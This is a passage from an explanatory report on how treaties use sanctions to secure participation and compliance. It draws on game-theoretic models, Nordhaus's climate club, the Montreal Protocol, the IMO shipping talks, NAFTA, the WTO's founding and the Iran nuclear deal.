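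Guzman would rely more on soft law, meaning norms that international organisations and tribunals issue without making them formally binding. States do not have to consent to each norm, and he wants the international community to expect more compliance with them. A state that would lose from such a norm can still ignore it, but would then face criticism or a worse reputation. Soft law is therefore most promising where a state loses little by complying, and less promising where it expects to lose a great deal, as with deep cuts in emissions.

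## What do sanctions change?

Compliance sanctions, such as fines for breaking a treaty's rules, can make membership more valuable because they make members' promises credible. Participation sanctions, such as tariffs on countries that refuse to join, make staying out worse, usually without improving what the treaty offers.

Suppose two states sign a treaty worth 10 to each of them if both comply. Either can gain another 6 by cheating in secret, which costs the other 16. Each state then does better by cheating whatever the other does, and if both cheat, the treaty is worth nothing to either. A fine that stops both from cheating raises the treaty's value to each from 0 to 10. A government may therefore welcome a fine that applies to itself, because otherwise the other state would have little reason to believe its promise.

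If inspectors detect cheating half the time, the fine must be at least 12, since half of 12 cancels the gain of 6. If they also wrongly fine a compliant member one time in ten, a fine of 12 costs that member 1.2 on average. Such mistakes also weaken deterrence, because complying no longer guarantees that a state avoids the fine. Cheating now raises the chance of a fine from 10 to 50 per cent, so the fine must rise to 15 to cancel the gain, and the expected cost to a compliant member rises to 1.5. In general, if *G* is the gain from cheating, *d* the chance that a cheat pays the fine and *e* the chance that a compliant member does, the fine must be at least *G*/(*d* − *e*). At that level, a compliant member expects to lose *eG*/(*d* − *e*).

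Heavier fines can therefore deter joining as well as cheating. When outsiders to the polluted-sea treaty faced a penalty of 9, State C was only 1 better off inside, so an expected loss of 1.5 from mistaken fines would keep it out. The members could raise the penalty on outsiders to 9.5 or improve their inspections. If inspectors caught 90 per cent of cheats and made no more mistakes than before, a fine of 7.5 would be enough to deter cheating. A compliant member would then expect to lose only 0.75, and C would join.

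Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that the main difficulty is getting states to join and stay. A member can usually withdraw after giving notice, so a penalty for cheating does little to deter it if it can leave without consequence. The worst a cheating member would normally do is behave as it would outside the treaty. If the other members have a credible penalty large enough to stop it from leaving, they can also deter smaller violations with smaller penalties, which are easier to carry out. Barrett concludes that a treaty that solves the participation problem also solves the compliance problem. This assumes that members can see violations. If states can cheat in secret, members still need inspections good enough to identify the cheats.

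States comply with most of the treaties they sign. Barrett points out that they would also do so if they signed only treaties that required little more than they would have done anyway. Their compliance therefore doesn't show that penalties for cheating are unnecessary.

### Why treaties without penalties tend to be small or shallow

There is no world government to enforce treaties, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, with each member better off staying in than leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models of such treaties and found that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. Later research on climate treaties reached much the same result, which Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls the "small coalition paradox". Without penalties on outsiders, a stable treaty tends either to have few members or to require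 little of them.

An example with identical countries and the kinds of costs and damages Nordhaus assumes in his simplest model shows why. Every ton that any country cuts is worth 1 to each country, and cutting *q* tons costs a country *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 ton, because any further cut would cost it more than it gains. A coalition of *m* countries takes account of the benefit to all its members, so each member cuts *m* tons. Together they cut *m*² tons, and each has a payoff of *m*² − *m*²/2 = *m*²/2.

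If one member leaves, the others reduce their cuts to *m* − 1 tons each, because they now count the benefit to one fewer country. The country that left cuts 1 ton, and its payoff is (*m* − 1)² + 1/2. Countries that were never in the coalition cut 1 ton each in either case, so they don't affect the comparison.

| Members | Cut by each member | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
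| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

With three members, each is indifferent between staying and leaving, but with four, each does better by leaving. This limit is the same however many countries there are in the world. If ten countries acted alone, each would get 9.5. Full cooperation would give each 50, a very large improvement on the no-treaty baseline, but any one of the ten would prefer to leave and get 81.5.

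The penalty needed to keep a member in is the difference between the last two columns, (*m* − 1)(*m* − 3)/2, which rises from 1.5 for four countries to 31.5 for ten. Barrett similarly concludes, in more general terms, that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would do the most good, because free riding is then most tempting and only a large penalty would deter it.

Countries can also keep everyone participating by agreeing to do very little. Barrett calls this a consensus treaty. Nobody appears to be free riding, but each country does less than it would under the best joint plan. He thinks this may still be the better choice for climate change, because a given cut in emissions costs less when more countries share it.

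*Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) relates the choice to the distribution of power. In its model, the largest state decides how much to demand of the others, knowing that some will refuse if it demands too much. A very large leading state forms a small coalition whose members contribute heavily, while one with less of an advantage brings in more countries and asks less of them. Bourany (2024) also treats climate agreements as a choice between deep cuts by a few countries and wide membership.

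Barrett argues that full cooperation may be impossible when three or more states can renegotiate, even if they deal with one another for decades. In theory, states that care enough about the future could sustain almost any agreement by threatening to stop cooperating once somebody cheats. He objects that they would not carry out the threat, because the other states would still be better off cooperating after a violation. They would therefore renegotiate, and a state that expected this would have little to fear from cheating.

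### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus's solution is to penalise outsiders through trade. Members of his "climate club" agree on a minimum carbon price, for example 25 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide, and each chooses whether to reach it with a tax or tradable permits. They also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the club.

More common proposals would tax imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. Nordhaus thinks these would be complicated and would put little pressure on countries outside the agreement. For example, coal-fired power stations are a major source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a border tax on carbon would hardly affect those stations. A tariff on everything a country exports gives it a much stronger reason to join.

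He tested the idea in a model with 15 regions, using economic data for 2011. He ran it with four carbon prices, from 12.50 to 100 dollars, and tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. In each run, he set the carbon price equal to the assumed worldwide damage from a ton of emissions.

- With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. When he started the model with the rich countries that had accepted binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, that coalition always collapsed.
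- At 12.50 and 25 dollars, tariffs of about 2 per cent or more were enough for full participation.
- At 50 dollars, a tariff of 5 per cent achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation. At 6 per cent, two regions still stayed out.
- At 100 dollars, some regions stayed out even with a tariff of 10 per cent.

The club has trouble attracting members at high carbon prices because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the tariff's cost to an outsider does not. With medium tariffs, a target price of 100 dollars even produced a lower average carbon price than a target of 50 dollars, because so few countries joined.

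Nordhaus examines the United States' choice between joining and staying out when the carbon price is 25 dollars and the other rich countries are already members. Without a tariff, the United States gains 7.0 billion dollars a year by staying out and loses 1.2 billion by joining. With a 4 per cent tariff, it loses 8.6 billion by staying out and gains 35.5 billion by joining.

Most of this swing comes from what the United States gains as a member. The tariff costs it 15.6 billion a year as an outsider but earns it 36.7 billion a year as a member, because it can then levy the tariff on the countries that remain outside. Here a participation sanction does add to the value of joining, at the outsiders' expense. This gain shrinks as more countries join and disappears once every country is a member.

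Whether the club leaves its members better off depends on the baseline. Regions join because they do better as members than as penalised outsiders. But they were worse off than with no cooperation in 69 cases, or 12 per cent of the combinations of region, carbon price and positive tariff. The losers were mainly South Africa and a group of countries that Nordhaus calls Eurasia. Both emit a lot of carbon for what they produce, and they had to pay for either expensive emissions cuts or tariffs on their exports.

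With modest carbon prices, however, Nordhaus finds that every region, including those that do not join, prefers a club with penalties to a world without penalties. The cuts made by members are worth more to these outsiders than the tariffs cost them. A state can therefore have good reason to support a rule that would penalise it for staying out, if it brings in enough other states. In this respect, a participation sanction can resemble a fine for cheating, because each state accepts the threat so that it also applies to the others.

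The claim that nobody joins without a tariff depends partly on the rules of the model. Nordhaus does not allow side payments, and he counts a coalition as stable only if no group of countries could do better by changing sides together. Yu and colleagues allowed payments and found many stable coalitions without penalties. Nordhaus excludes payments because he thinks they make coalitions unstable. For example, if three countries agree to divide a surplus of 300 equally and a majority can decide, two of them can propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80.

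Newer modelling supports the contrast between his tariff and a border tax on carbon. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* models many countries and industries and finds that carbon border taxes alone deliver 3.4 per cent of what the best worldwide carbon price would achieve. A climate club delivers 33 to 68 per cent of the best possible carbon reduction, depending on whether the European Union starts it alone, with the United States, or with both the United States and China.

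### What happens when outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumes that countries first amend trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) regard this assumption as the weak point of his analysis. They do not believe a country would keep a promise not to retaliate, because a country that faces a tariff does better by imposing one in return.

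In their model, *N* identical countries choose whether to join a club that cuts emissions. Members and outsiders impose tariffs on each other, while countries on the same side trade freely. Let *f* be what a country saves by not cutting emissions, and *g* what it gains from free trade with one partner compared with a trade war. If *k* other countries have joined, a new member gains free trade with those *k* and loses it with the remaining *N* − 1 − *k*. Joining therefore pays only if

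*k* > (*N* − 1)/2 + *f*/(2*g*).

A country is better off in the club if more than half of the other countries have joined, and better off outside it if fewer have. Because of this tipping point, a small club that starts a trade war may collapse. If *f* is larger than *g*(*N* − 1), no country gains by joining, however many others have joined.

Hagen and Schneider (2021) also find a threshold when outsiders retaliate. Trade sanctions make small coalitions less attractive and large ones more attractive, so they are useful only once a large coalition already exists. Even then, the world as a whole can be worse off, because the damage to trade may exceed the benefit to the climate.

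Barrett and Dannenberg tested their model on students at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five. The players could keep trade separate from contributions to a common good, or link the two, so that contributors and non-contributors put tariffs on each other. The instructions did not mention trade or the climate. When free trade was very valuable, a player under the linked rules earned more by contributing if at least three of the other four did. When free trade was less valuable, all four had to contribute for this to be true.

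In some groups, one vote imposed the linked rules on everyone. In others, linkage required three or four votes out of five, depending on the tipping point, and those who voted for it had to contribute.

| Value of free trade | One vote imposes the link | Link requires three or four votes |
|---|---|---|
| High | 19 of 20 groups tried it; 15 coordinated very successfully | 19 of 20 groups tried it; almost all coordinated well |
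| Low | All 20 groups tried it; fewer than half succeeded | Three-quarters of the 20 groups tried it and succeeded |

Requiring several votes made groups slower to try linkage, especially when free trade was less valuable, but it protected them from starting a trade war with too few members. A real treaty can provide the same protection by entering into force only after enough states have ratified it. A state then risks little by signing early, because it has no obligations unless the treaty has enough members to work. The experiment shows that people can miss an outcome that would benefit them all, even when the rules are simple, but the players were students earning a few cents a point, so we can't infer from it how governments would behave in a trade dispute.

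### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known environmental treaty that penalises non-parties. It bans trade between parties and non-parties in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. It also included a threat to restrict trade in products made using these chemicals, but the parties never needed to carry it out.

Barrett explains that the trade ban was credible because members had their own reason to enforce it. Without it, manufacturers could have moved to countries that had not joined and sold the same chemicals back to members that had cut production. The threat of trade restrictions also helped keep members compliant. When Russia indicated that it might not comply, the other parties signalled that they might restrict its trade, and according to Barrett this worked.

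There is also some statistical evidence that the trade ban led countries to join. Barrett and Dannenberg cite 2015 work by Wagner showing that early ratifications by some countries caused others to ratify because of the trade restriction. Their model would predict this, since a ban on trade with non-members hurts an outside country more when more of its trading partners are members.

Rich countries also later agreed to cover the costs of complying with the treaty for developing countries, many of which had contributed little to the problem and had other priorities. China and India, where demand for the chemicals was growing, stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund for these payments. The trade ban had evidently not been enough to bring them in by then, although it may have made them willing to accept a smaller payment.

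Barrett thinks payments served a different purpose from the trade ban. He argues that if states must enforce a treaty themselves, payments alone barely increase the cooperation those states can sustain, because somebody has to make the rich countries pay. In the ozone treaty, payments changed the problem from getting industrialised countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to finance cuts elsewhere. The payments extended the treaty to countries that would otherwise have lost by joining.

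It is difficult to say how much each measure contributed to the treaty's success. The ban and the payments operated together for most of the treaty's history, and countries that saw cuts as worthwhile on their own, as the United States did, needed neither.

Barrett doubts that the same penalties would work for climate change. CFCs were a small group of products, whereas making almost anything releases greenhouse gases. Customs officers could not realistically calculate the emissions behind every import. Nordhaus's uniform tariff avoids that calculation, but it would affect far more trade than the Montreal Protocol did and give outsiders much more reason to retaliate. Nordhaus warns that the danger to the trading system is serious, and that such a club is justified only if its benefits for the climate are clear.

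### How often do sanctions succeed?

The most widely cited figures come from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, they examined 115 cases since the First World War and counted 40 of them, about a third, as successes. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target had done what the sender wanted and, separately, from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions had contributed. A case was a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more.

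The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in 1997 and accepted only five. In his view, military force had settled 18 of the others. In eight he found no evidence that the target had conceded, six were not really economic sanctions, and three were impossible to judge. That would reduce the success rate to about 4 per cent. Elliott replied that Pape's test was too strict, because governments often use sanctions alongside other pressure and he gave sanctions no credit when force was also involved. The two rates differ partly because the two sides read the history differently, and partly because the higher rate counts cases where sanctions helped, while Pape's counts only those where they succeeded by themselves.

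Neither rate measures how well threats work. Barrett points out that members never have to impose a penalty that is credible and large enough, because nobody defies it. Counts made up mainly of imposed sanctions therefore miss many successes. In 2003, Daniel Drezner examined American economic pressure on other countries and found that many of the concessions came at the threat stage. Counts of this kind can also miss failures, since a government may threaten sanctions, be refused and do nothing.

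In the late 1970s, new laws made American sanctions against states seeking nuclear weapons much more credible. Nicholas Miller found in a 2014 study that sanctions since then had a poor record of stopping weapons programmes already under way, but that the threat of them had discouraged other states from starting one. States that depended heavily on the United States for trade or security had the most to lose, so they tended not to start. Those that did were mostly isolated countries with little to lose from sanctions, and someone who looked only at them would conclude that the policy had failed.

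Miller used statistical evidence on countries from 1950 to 2000 and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Many states had other reasons not to start a weapons programme, including alliances and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it is hard to be certain why a particular state did not start one. But his explanation fits both the decline in new programmes and the low success rate of sanctions against existing ones.

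For treaties, his results suggest that a penalty will work better if it is announced in advance than if it is devised after a state has refused to join, and that it will work best on states that depend on the members. This is a serious limitation if the states whose participation matters most depend little on the members, as would probably be the case for an agreement to limit frontier AI.

Threats are also less credible when carrying them out is expensive. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott found that sanctions usually cost the sender as well as the target. Nordhaus gives the example of European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which are likely to raise energy prices in Europe. His club tariff is meant to avoid this problem, because trade models suggest a country can gain from a small tariff if its partners do not retaliate. If they do retaliate, the tariff also costs the club's members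 money, and the target has reason to doubt that they will keep it in place.

Stone and colleagues cite Drezner's earlier finding that sanctions become less effective when the coalition imposing them is large. One explanation is that a large coalition is harder to hold together, since each member would prefer to let the others bear the cost. If so, countries can free ride on enforcing a treaty just as they can on the treaty itself.

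### Penalties for joining

Opponents of a treaty can use sanctions too. In April 2025, governments at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping regulator, approved a draft "net-zero framework" for greenhouse gas emissions from ships. The framework would set two levels of limits on emissions from ships' fuel, and ships that exceeded them would have to buy "remedial units". The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries adopt cleaner shipping. Governments still had to vote to adopt the framework.

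The United States tried to stop the Net Zero Framework for international shipping. *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*, by the American law firm Beveridge & Diamond, dates the start of this campaign to 9 April 2025, when the United States left the talks and warned of "reciprocal measures". In August, four American cabinet secretaries declared in the US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* that the country would not accept an environmental agreement that "unduly or unfairly burdens the United States".

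The threats became specific in October, just before the vote. They included limits on port access and crew visas, extra port fees, penalties in government contracts, and possible sanctions on officials who promoted climate policies. ENGINE's *US renews threat against IMO states backing Net Zero Framework* quotes the State Department's promise to fight by "imposing costs on countries if they support the NZF". Governments then postponed the decision for a year.

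Unlike a climate club's tariff, such a threat discourages states from joining. If *qᵢ* is the penalty that opponents impose on state *i* for joining, the participation test becomes *tᵢ* − *qᵢ* ≥ *oᵢ* − *pᵢ*. A treaty can therefore fail the test even if members penalise outsiders and every state would be better off with the treaty than without one. To cancel the threat, members would have to raise their penalty on outsiders by the same amount or compensate those who join.

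In the shipping case, the United States threatened to penalize governments for supporting the framework, which needed a vote to pass. A government that wanted it to pass could withhold its own vote and hope that enough others would vote for it and bear the penalty. If many supporters did this, the vote could fail even with most governments in favor of the framework.

Governments met again in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and still did not vote on it. On the last day, MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026) reported that the chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, Laura DiBella, had warned major flag states (the countries where ships are registered) that supporting the original proposal could have consequences worth "billions of dollars".

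The meeting instead agreed on an outline for a new text, which governments will negotiate in April 2027. The new rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030 (Gao 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

The new outline is also weaker. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline replaces the two levels of limits with a single one, which would split in two at an unspecified later date. Companies that miss their targets could invest in cleaner shipping, and earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. Small island states already saw the original framework as a compromise, because they wanted a flat charge on all shipping emissions.

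It is uncertain how much of this was due to the American threats. The timing suggests that they mattered in October 2025, but nobody knows how the vote would have gone without them. The European Union, China, Brazil and most other countries supported the framework, and the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) attributes the latest delay to a handful of countries. But Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had their own reasons to oppose a carbon price. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, also mentioned changes of government, shifting priorities and unexpected conflicts, and said that forcing a decision could make the rules harder to put into practice.

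Shipowners still face carbon charges despite the delay, because regional rules continue to develop. Gao reports that the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants a global system to replace these regional charges so that ships do not pay twice for the same emissions. Shipowners may therefore see the framework as a new tax if they compare it with today's costs, but as a cheaper and simpler alternative if they expect more regional charges.

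## Does joining prove that a state gained?

Regional carbon charges have made a global system more attractive to shipowners, including those who would rather pay nothing. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber gives a similar explanation for why states join agreements that leave them worse off than before. Once other states go ahead without them, they can no longer keep the old situation, and being left out may be worse than joining.

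State C joined the polluted-sea treaty at a loss only because of the penalty on outsiders. The leaders in Gruber's theory rely on "go-it-alone power" rather than such a penalty.

### How a state can lose without a threat

Suppose states D and E can sign a trade agreement with or without state F. The payoffs below are changes from today, in billions of dollars. If nobody signed, today's situation would continue.

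| Situation | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D and E sign without F | 6 | 6 | −5 |
| All three sign | 8 | 8 | −2 |

If D and E sign alone, they start buying from each other some of the goods they used to buy from F, which leaves F 5 worse off. F can win back some of those sales by joining, but it must accept rules that D and E wrote to suit their own industries. F most prefers no agreement, then joining, then staying out while the others sign. D and E most prefer an agreement among all three, then one between the two of them, then none.

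F therefore joins. It is 3 better off than as an unsanctioned outsider and 2 worse off than with no treaty. F has the right to refuse the treaty but not to stop D and E from signing one, so refusing cannot restore the outcome in the first row of the table. D and E could compensate F and still gain, because its membership is worth 4 to them and F loses only 2. But they don't need to, because F will join for anything better than −5.

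D and E gain from going ahead even if F does nothing in response, and they may not have thought about F at all, so they are not threatening it. A state that threatens a tariff usually expects to lose something by imposing it, so its target may doubt that it will. F has no such reason to doubt that D and E will go ahead. If an agreement without F would instead leave D and E with −1 each, they would sign it only to put pressure on F, and F could refuse to join and expect them to back down. One way to tell the two situations apart is to ask whether D and E would still sign if F could never join.

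Gruber's result also requires that the leaders' agreement hurt outsiders. Without penalties, a state joins only if its treaty payoff *tᵢ* is at least its outsider position *oᵢ*. If the others' agreement helps outsiders or leaves them unaffected, *oᵢ* is at least the no-treaty position *bᵢ*, so *tᵢ* ≥ *bᵢ*. Joining then proves that the state expects to do at least as well as it would with no treaty. This is true of the polluted sea, because cleaner water helps every state on the coast. A trade agreement, however, can divert business away from outsiders and push *oᵢ* below *bᵢ*. A state might then join with a *tᵢ* between the two, which would leave it worse off than with no treaty.

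In a later chapter, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (2004), Gruber argues that the states with the most influence over an institution's design are those least unhappy without it and those able to make the old situation unavailable. State C could bargain hard because it would do well with no treaty, while D and E can do so because they can stop F from keeping the old situation.

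### The view that everyone gains

Gruber argues against a view that political scientists associate most closely with Robert Keohane, who explains how self-interested states cooperate without a world government. On this view, institutions monitor members, supply reliable information and link issues so that states can trade concessions. States can then make deals that distrust would otherwise prevent. As Milner explains in *Globalization, Development, and International Institutions*, scholars often infer that every member benefits, reasoning that membership is voluntary and a state will join only if it expects to do better inside than outside.

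In a review of Gruber's book *Ruling the World*, Cafruny (2001) reports that Gruber thinks the rival neorealist school, which puts more weight on power, tends to make the same assumption. For example, Stephen Krasner argues that many possible agreements would benefit everyone and that the strongest states choose the one they like best. On this view, gains can be very unequal, but no state loses.

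Joining does not prove that a state gained if being outside the institution is worse than it was before the institution existed. Milner accepts this. She notes that developing countries' rush to join the main economic institutions suggests that they prefer membership to staying out, but she leaves open whether they would be better off if the institutions had never existed.

In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance (2001) credits Gruber with new insights into why states join institutions when balance-of-power thinking suggests that they should not. F, for example, joins D and E, although weaker states might be expected to band together against them. Rosecrance disagrees with Gruber about why such balancing has declined and why institutions have become stronger and more numerous. This criticism concerns how much Gruber's theory explains, so someone could accept it and still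 think that states sometimes face F's choice.

Slapin (2007) objects in *Exit Costs, Veto Rights, and Integration* that Gruber treats two kinds of harm as one. A member may have to follow a policy it dislikes, while a state that stays out may damage its reputation with other governments, investors and firms. Joining a respected organisation can also improve a state's reputation, whatever its government thinks of the rules. A government's complaints about the rules are therefore not enough to show that the state lost overall.

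### The reluctant members of NAFTA

The United States and Canada signed a free trade agreement in 1988. In June 1990, the American and Mexican presidents announced they would pursue one too, and Canada joined the talks in February 1991. The resulting North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in 1994. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999), Gruber argues that the Canadian and Mexican governments both intensely disliked the arrangement but joined even though no one bullied or coerced them.

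Canada fits the theory fairly well. Cameron (1991), in *North American Free Trade, Public Goods, and Asymmetrical Bargaining*, reports that Canada had little trade with Mexico to gain from. Mexico took less than half a per cent of its exports in 1989. Canadian officials mainly wanted to protect the benefits of the 1988 agreement. If the United States signed a separate deal with each country, American firms would have preferential access to every market, while Canadian firms would have it only to the American one. Economists compared this to a wheel with the United States as the hub and the other countries as spokes, and Canada's trade minister, John Crosbie, said that Canada intended to be part of the hub.

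Cameron also gives reasons to doubt that staying out would have harmed Canada much. Mexico's market was about 3 per cent the size of the American one, and tariff-free access to it was probably a minor consideration for firms deciding where to invest. Canada was reluctant partly because of domestic politics. Many Canadians saw few benefits from the 1988 agreement, and three provinces with about half the population had elected governments that opposed NAFTA.

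Mexico is a harder case for Gruber. Its president helped start the talks, and Cameron describes the country as seeking economic benefits from them. The American government also hoped an agreement would lock in Mexico's market reforms, which the Mexican administration wanted to keep. Gruber's account could still be right if the 1988 agreement had already made Mexico's position worse. But Mexico's government may have regretted that agreement and still expected NAFTA to leave the country better off than it had been before 1988.

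The American government knew that exclusion could put pressure on other countries. In 1988, James Baker, later Secretary of State, argued that deals with individual countries could provide leverage against those that kept their markets closed. He wrote, "If all nations are not ready, we will begin with those that are." The leaders in Gruber's theory need not intend any harm, but real leaders may welcome the pressure as well as the direct gains.

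Studies of NAFTA's effects don't settle whether the late joiners lost. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, cites reviews from 2012 and 2013 that found small but positive economic effects. Andrée, de la Cueva and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing North American Trade*, argue that the agreement hurt workers in all three countries. Both could be right, since a small average gain is compatible with large losses for some workers. Lusztig and James cite a 2002 poll in which Mexicans were the most likely to think their country had lost from NAFTA, yet no member had seriously considered leaving when Lusztig and James wrote. Gruber would predict this pattern, but it would also appear if Mexico had gained and its voters blamed NAFTA for unrelated problems.

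### Europe's monetary system

The European Monetary System, which began in 1979, limited movements between European currencies and prepared the way for monetary union. In *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power* (1999), Gruber argues that Italy and the United Kingdom joined only because France and Germany could create the system without them. Both would have preferred to keep the earlier floating exchange rates, but they no longer considered this viable.

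Gerald Schneider and Lars-Erik Cederman's work on Britain's changing bargaining power, which Slapin cites, supports part of this account. In 1974, Britain could credibly threaten to leave the European Community, which gave it leverage in renegotiating its terms of membership. In the 1978 talks on the monetary system, France and Germany answered a similar threat by saying they would exclude Britain unless it backed down. They did the same in the 1980s to make Margaret Thatcher accept majority voting on the single market.

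These episodes show that France and Germany had power over Britain because they could go ahead without it. The episodes also look more like threats than Gruber's account suggests, because France and Germany made exclusion conditional on what Britain did. Whether the two states were only describing what they would have done anyway depends on how much they would have gained from a system without Britain.

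Britain's later choices also complicate the case. It took part in the wider system from the start but kept the pound out of the central part, the exchange-rate mechanism, until 1990. It left the mechanism two years later when it could not defend the pound's value, and it never adopted the euro. The British government evidently found staying out of the mechanism bearable for most of this period. Italy left in the same crisis but returned in 1996 and adopted the euro, which suggests that its governments thought staying out would be worse than returning.

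For both NAFTA and the monetary system, there is better evidence that governments worried about exclusion than that they would have preferred no agreement at all. The evidence that they actually lost is weaker still. Showing a loss would require estimating how Canada would have done if the United States had never negotiated with Mexico, or how Italy would have done if European currencies had continued to float.

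### How the United States and Europe created the WTO

The founding of the World Trade Organization in 1995 is better documented. The most-favoured-nation rule of the GATT, the 1947 trade agreement, required each member to offer every other member its lowest tariffs. When the large economies negotiated tariff cuts with one another, developing countries received the same cuts without having to open their own markets much. The large economies tolerated this free riding because they had little interest in selling to small markets.

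By the 1980s, the United States and the European Community wanted more from developing countries, including protection for patents and new rules on services. Most developing countries had refused to accept several of the agreements on offer. Steinberg (2009), in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*, describes how the two largest markets overcame this resistance in 1991 with a plan that their negotiators at first called "the power play":

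1. The United States and the European Community would withdraw from the 1947 agreement, which would end their duty to give its other members their lowest tariffs.
2. They would sign a new agreement, the GATT 1994, with substantively the same text.
3. They would extend its guarantee of low tariffs only to countries that accepted the whole package of WTO agreements.

A developing country could no longer keep its guaranteed access to the two markets without accepting the rest of the agreements. Diplomats used a more neutral name for this arrangement, the "single undertaking". Guzman relies on the plan to explain why developing countries accepted the WTO's patent rules.

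The United States and Europe would have gained from new rules on services and patents even if they had applied them only to each other, but they could have done that without leaving the old agreement. Replacing it with an almost identical text had little value except that it let them withdraw guaranteed access from countries that refused the package. If the test is whether they would have done the same had nobody else been able to join, replacing the agreement was a participation sanction rather than a use of go-it-alone power. Posner and Weisbach's principle allows for such pressure if it counts treaties that states join under threat.

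Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, explains how a state could consent to an agreement that leaves it worse off, even in an organisation that decides by consensus. In law-based bargaining, states rely on the formal rules, which let any member block a decision, so the results are Pareto improvements with roughly balanced gains. In power-based bargaining, states also use advantages from outside the rules, such as access to a large market, so the results are lopsided and may leave some members worse off. Steinberg finds that governments launched trade rounds through law-based bargaining but settled the binding rules and concluded the rounds through power-based bargaining.

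A consensus therefore shows only that no member preferred to block the decision. In 1947, a country that refused a new agreement kept its existing rights, but after the power play, a country that refused lost the most valuable of them.

### Did developing countries lose?

Some states probably lost by joining, at least at first. Milner cites economic models in which the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, mainly benefited rich countries and reduced the national income of some developing ones. Many developing countries' governments later considered the deal unbalanced. They had received limited access to rich countries' markets, and the new rules were more expensive to carry out than they had expected.

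The size of the loss depends on what would have happened without the WTO. The 1947 agreement might not have continued as before. Steinberg notes that in the 1970s and 1980s the United States increasingly responded to trade disputes by threatening its own sanctions. Milner thinks developing countries would probably have done worse negotiating one-to-one with rich countries than in a large group, where they could join forces. A country could therefore be worse off in the WTO than under the old agreement, yet better off than if the Uruguay Round had failed.

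The commitments also required less of some countries than they seemed to. Milner reports that many poor countries promised only to keep their tariffs below ceilings far higher than the rates they were charging. Many others had opened their markets on their own initiative before they joined. Patent rules, however, required countries to change their laws and pay more to foreign companies.

Membership also became more useful with time. From 1995, developing countries combined their demands so that the United States and Europe could not win them over with separate offers, and they blocked many proposals. The power play would also be difficult to repeat. By 2009, the European Community had trade agreements covering about 40 countries, and the United States had agreements with 15. Steinberg explains that each agreement contains its own most-favoured-nation clause, so these partners would keep their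 access even if they lost their WTO rights.

### Iran and the relief from sanctions

Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 mainly to escape sanctions that were already in place. The UN Security Council had begun imposing sanctions in 2006, after Iran refused to suspend uranium enrichment, and the United States and the European Union later added severe restrictions on Iranian oil and banking. Under its agreement with the United States, China, Russia, France, Britain and Germany, Iran was to limit enrichment and allow closer inspections in return for relief from most nuclear-related sanctions.

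The table uses invented figures to compare Iran's position at each stage with its position before the sanctions.

| Stage | Cost of sanctions | Cost of nuclear limits | Iran's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sanctions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sanctions, no agreement | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Agreement as signed | 2 | 3 | −5 |
| United States reimposes its sanctions | 8 | 3 | −11 |
| Iran drops the limits | 8 | 0 | −8 |
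| UN sanctions return | 10 | 0 | −10 |

On these figures, the agreement leaves Iran 5 better off than it was under sanctions and 5 worse off than before them. Suppose sanctions make a state worse off by *s*, the agreement reverses *r* of that loss, and its limits make the state worse off by *c*. The state gains from signing whenever *r* > *c*, but it still ends up *s* − *r* + *c* below its position before the sanctions. An agreement that offers only sanctions relief can never fully restore that position.

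By 2015, the sanctions on Iran were part of both the status quo and the no-treaty baseline. The agreement could therefore be a Pareto improvement on both, even if Iran would have preferred its position in 2005. The same would be true of an AI agreement whose main attraction was relief from existing chip export controls.

The calculation leaves out some benefits of the agreement, which accepted a limited Iranian enrichment programme and may have reduced the risk of an attack. Iran's position in 2005 also might not have lasted, since other states could have responded to its nuclear programme with force if they had not used sanctions.

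The value of relief also depends on whether it lasts. In 2018, the United States left the agreement and reimposed its sanctions. Iran was then keeping to the limits for much less in return, and from 2019 it exceeded them in stages. In the table, dropping the limits improves Iran's position from −11 to −8.

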